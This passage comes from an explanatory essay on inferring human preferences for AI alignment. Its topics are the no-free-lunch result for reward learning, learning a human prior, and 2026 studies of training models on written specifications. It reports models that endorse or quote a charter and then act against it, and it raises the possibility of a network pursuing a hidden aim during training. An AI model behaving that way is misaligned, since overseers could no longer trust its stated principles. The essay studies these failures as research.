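| Cake at both meals | Badly at lunch, well in the evening | Cake, then cake |
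| Salad at lunch, cake in the evening | Always well | Salad, then cake |
| Cake at lunch, salad in the evening | Always badly | Cake, then salad |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Anything |

All five theories predict the same meals forever, so watching Ana for another year would not show which one is right, but the choice between them matters a great deal to her. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

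Learners usually overcome such results by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. Any explanation of Ana's behaviour lets us calculate her policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the last three rows. For instance, the third row needs only a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. The programs for these rows are therefore almost as short as the one for the simplest explanation.

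The second row is the first with both signs reversed. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the program for the second row is longer than the first by little more than two minus signs. Simplicity can't tell what Ana wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture supported by examples. The proofs assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Another language could make the reasonable explanation the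 shortest, since simplicity depends on the choice of language, as it does with "grue".

The result goes further than the narrow claim because asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem. Researchers who want to know whether a classifier should ignore a pixel change can show people the altered picture and ask. But if Ana says she regrets the cake, her answer is one more action to interpret, and a planner under which she acts correctly in the evenings only by accident can also have her deliberately misstate what she wants. People don't interpret each other this way, and they often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these don't come from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with plenty of data, would be enough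 to infer what people want.

### Teaching a network the human prior

In 2020, Christiano proposed replacing the network's prior with the human one. He worried that a network trained on questions people can check would also have to answer questions they can't, and that its own prior would then determine how it generalised. The network might, for example, predict well during training while pursuing some other aim. He wasn't sure how serious this would be in practice.

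A later explanation of the idea, by Beth Barnes, uses pictures of dogs. In the training set, every husky stands on snow. In the pictures that need labels, some stand on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" fits the training set, but so does "if the bottom half of the picture is white, it's a husky". People find the second rule absurd, even if they have never seen a husky, while a network may not. The procedure has three steps:

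1. Search for a set of background notes, z, that people find plausible and that would lead them to label the training pictures correctly.
2. Have people use the best notes to label a random sample of the new pictures.
3. Train a network on those labels and use it for the rest of the new pictures.

The first step chooses z to maximise

log P(z) + the sum over training pictures of log P(y | x, z),

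where both probabilities are human judgements: how plausible the notes are, and how likely label y is for picture x if the notes are true. In the last step, the network only meets pictures of the same kind as those it trained on. The step from snow to grass comes from people.

A human prior can decide between rules that fit the training data about equally well, but it must be very strong to outweigh a pattern that predicts better, and the more training pictures there are, the stronger it has to be. Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures, both rules give each correct label a probability of 99%, and people find the first rule 1,000 times more plausible. The first rule is then ahead by log 1,000, or about 6.9. But if the snow rule gave each correct label a probability of 99.7%, it would gain about 7.0 over the whole set and overtake the first rule.

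The notes are the hardest part, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* also treats how to represent them as the central issue. A list of facts about dogs might fit on a page, but notes that captured everything a large network learns would be about as long as the network's list of parameters. People would have to judge whether all of it was plausible, presumably with AI systems helping them piece by piece. One suggestion is to make the notes, z, a network with a written comment on each part. Someone would then have to notice if the part labeled "husky detector" actually detected snow.

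When a reader asked whether an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, Christiano said yes, because the final network only imitates human answers on a sample of pictures, as ordinary classifiers do. His proposal is meant to supply the right answers in new situations, leaving robustness as the remaining problem, which some extension of adversarial training might solve. If this works, it weakens Dai's objection about missing labels but not the one about what the attacker may do.

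### Writing the preference down

Language models may make much of this unnecessary. Early writers on alignment feared that a designer would leave out one essential value, such as the dislike of boredom, and end up with a powerful system that repeated a single pleasant experience forever. Davis cites Katja Grace's reply that image generators include nostrils when they produce faces, though a programmer writing rules for a face might forget them. Language models likewise put English adjectives in the right order, though no engineer specified the order. If capable models tend to form the concepts people have, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, a designer only needs to name the right one.

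A model trained on human writing can predict that most people would say Ana wants to eat better and gives in at night. In practice, the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires can then be stated briefly: interpret people as they would interpret each other. This doesn't contradict the broad claim, because the people who wrote the training text put their judgements into it.

Several developers now publish specifications of how their models should behave, and some researchers train models on them directly. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between general training on text and later training on examples of good behaviour, in which the model trains on large numbers of computer-written documents that discuss its specification. In one example, two models were given different documents explaining why an assistant preferred some cheeses to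 others. One set attributed the preferences to a commitment to affordable goods, and the other to a preference for American ones. Both models then trained on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed those cheese preferences. The paper reports that each model applied the value from its own documents to new cases.

The chats are like a labelled dataset that favours neither of two features, and the documents supply the preference for one of them. If a designer could do this for vision, they could tell a network in a sentence to use the animal and not the faint pattern. Li and colleagues also report that the method substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents.

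*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust such a preference is. The models had to assign ships to a trade route. Some first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a fictional seven-clause charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the largest model chose the charter's ship 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and the profitable ship 92% of the time after training on the profit documents.

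The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflicted and the answer went against what the model had read.

| Documents read first | All examples ambiguous | 2% of examples favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% follow the charter | 13% follow the charter |
| Profit | 92% maximise profit | 46% maximise profit |

The result in the first row makes some sense. Profit explains all 8,192 examples, the charter explains 8,028, and profit was the right answer whenever the two conflicted. A learner that fits its data should therefore move towards profit, as in the husky calculation. However, the preference also weakened when the evidence was balanced, with 10% of the examples favouring each motive. In real training, the 2% of examples that only profit explains could also be mistakes, since a 2% error rate would be good for many human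 raters.

Models only weakly learned to apply principles they had read about but not seen in training examples. In another experiment, the model read about all seven clauses of the charter. Its training examples all followed the charter, but none involved two of the clauses. On those two, it chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter at all. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank further when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

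A model can also learn the content of a specification without following it. The model that followed the charter 13% of the time discussed and endorsed it in conversation about as often as the one that followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of showing example answers, some models quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning and then chose profit anyway. Asking a model about its principles is therefore a poor test of whether it follows them. The vision experiments have no equivalent problem, since an image classifier has no stated view of what a cat is.

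Baines and colleagues point out that these experiments used invented rules and fairly short training, and that they had no access to what the leading companies do. But OpenAI, one of those companies, has reported similar trouble. In its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in situations close to the ones they described. The effect tended to disappear after the model had trained to reason, and it didn't extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, where a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

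*Self-CTRL* (2026) had better results with a different method, which rewards a model when its behaviour agrees with a rule stated in words. Training covered eight of ten categories of request, and agreement also improved in the other two and for principles left out of training. But agreement rose whether training changed the behaviour or the stated rules, so a model could become more consistent by describing its faults accurately. Those descriptions would be useful, but the model would still not be following the rule that people wanted.

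*SpecEval* (2025) carried out what it calls the first systematic audit of models already in use against their developers' published specifications. One model wrote test requests for each statement in a specification, the model being tested answered them, and a third model judged the answers. The audit found significant gaps between the specifications and the models' behavior. Because the judge was also a language model, some of these gaps could reflect how it interpreted the specifications.

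### Questions without agreed answers

The participants in Tramèr and colleagues' study nearly always agreed about unaltered digits, but there is no similar agreement about values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known gambling puzzle. Some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of survey questions can affect what people say they value.

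"Interpret people as they would interpret each other" doesn't specify which people, or how much thought they should have given the matter. With a written specification, somebody at the company simply decides. An audit like *SpecEval* can then test whether a model does what its developer wrote, but not whether the developer wrote the right thing. For pictures, these two questions are nearly the same, because almost everyone agrees on what a cat is.

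In another respect, vision makes the problem look worse than it is. Most people who use an AI system aren't trying to break it, so a model that follows its specification in nearly all ordinary conversations may be good enough for them, just as a brittle classifier is good enough for sorting holiday photographs. Worst cases matter when a malicious user looks for them, or when the system can find them while searching for a plan that scores well.

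Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't contain the adversarial example problem, since nine thousand papers had made very limited progress on it. Fort, however, thinks it has to be solved on the way to alignment. Carlini seems right wherever designers can limit the options a system searches. If a system picks one of ten plans written by people, a flawed scoring function has only ten chances to go wrong, and people can read all ten plans. Limiting the search gets harder as systems work for longer on their own and choose from plans that nobody has read.
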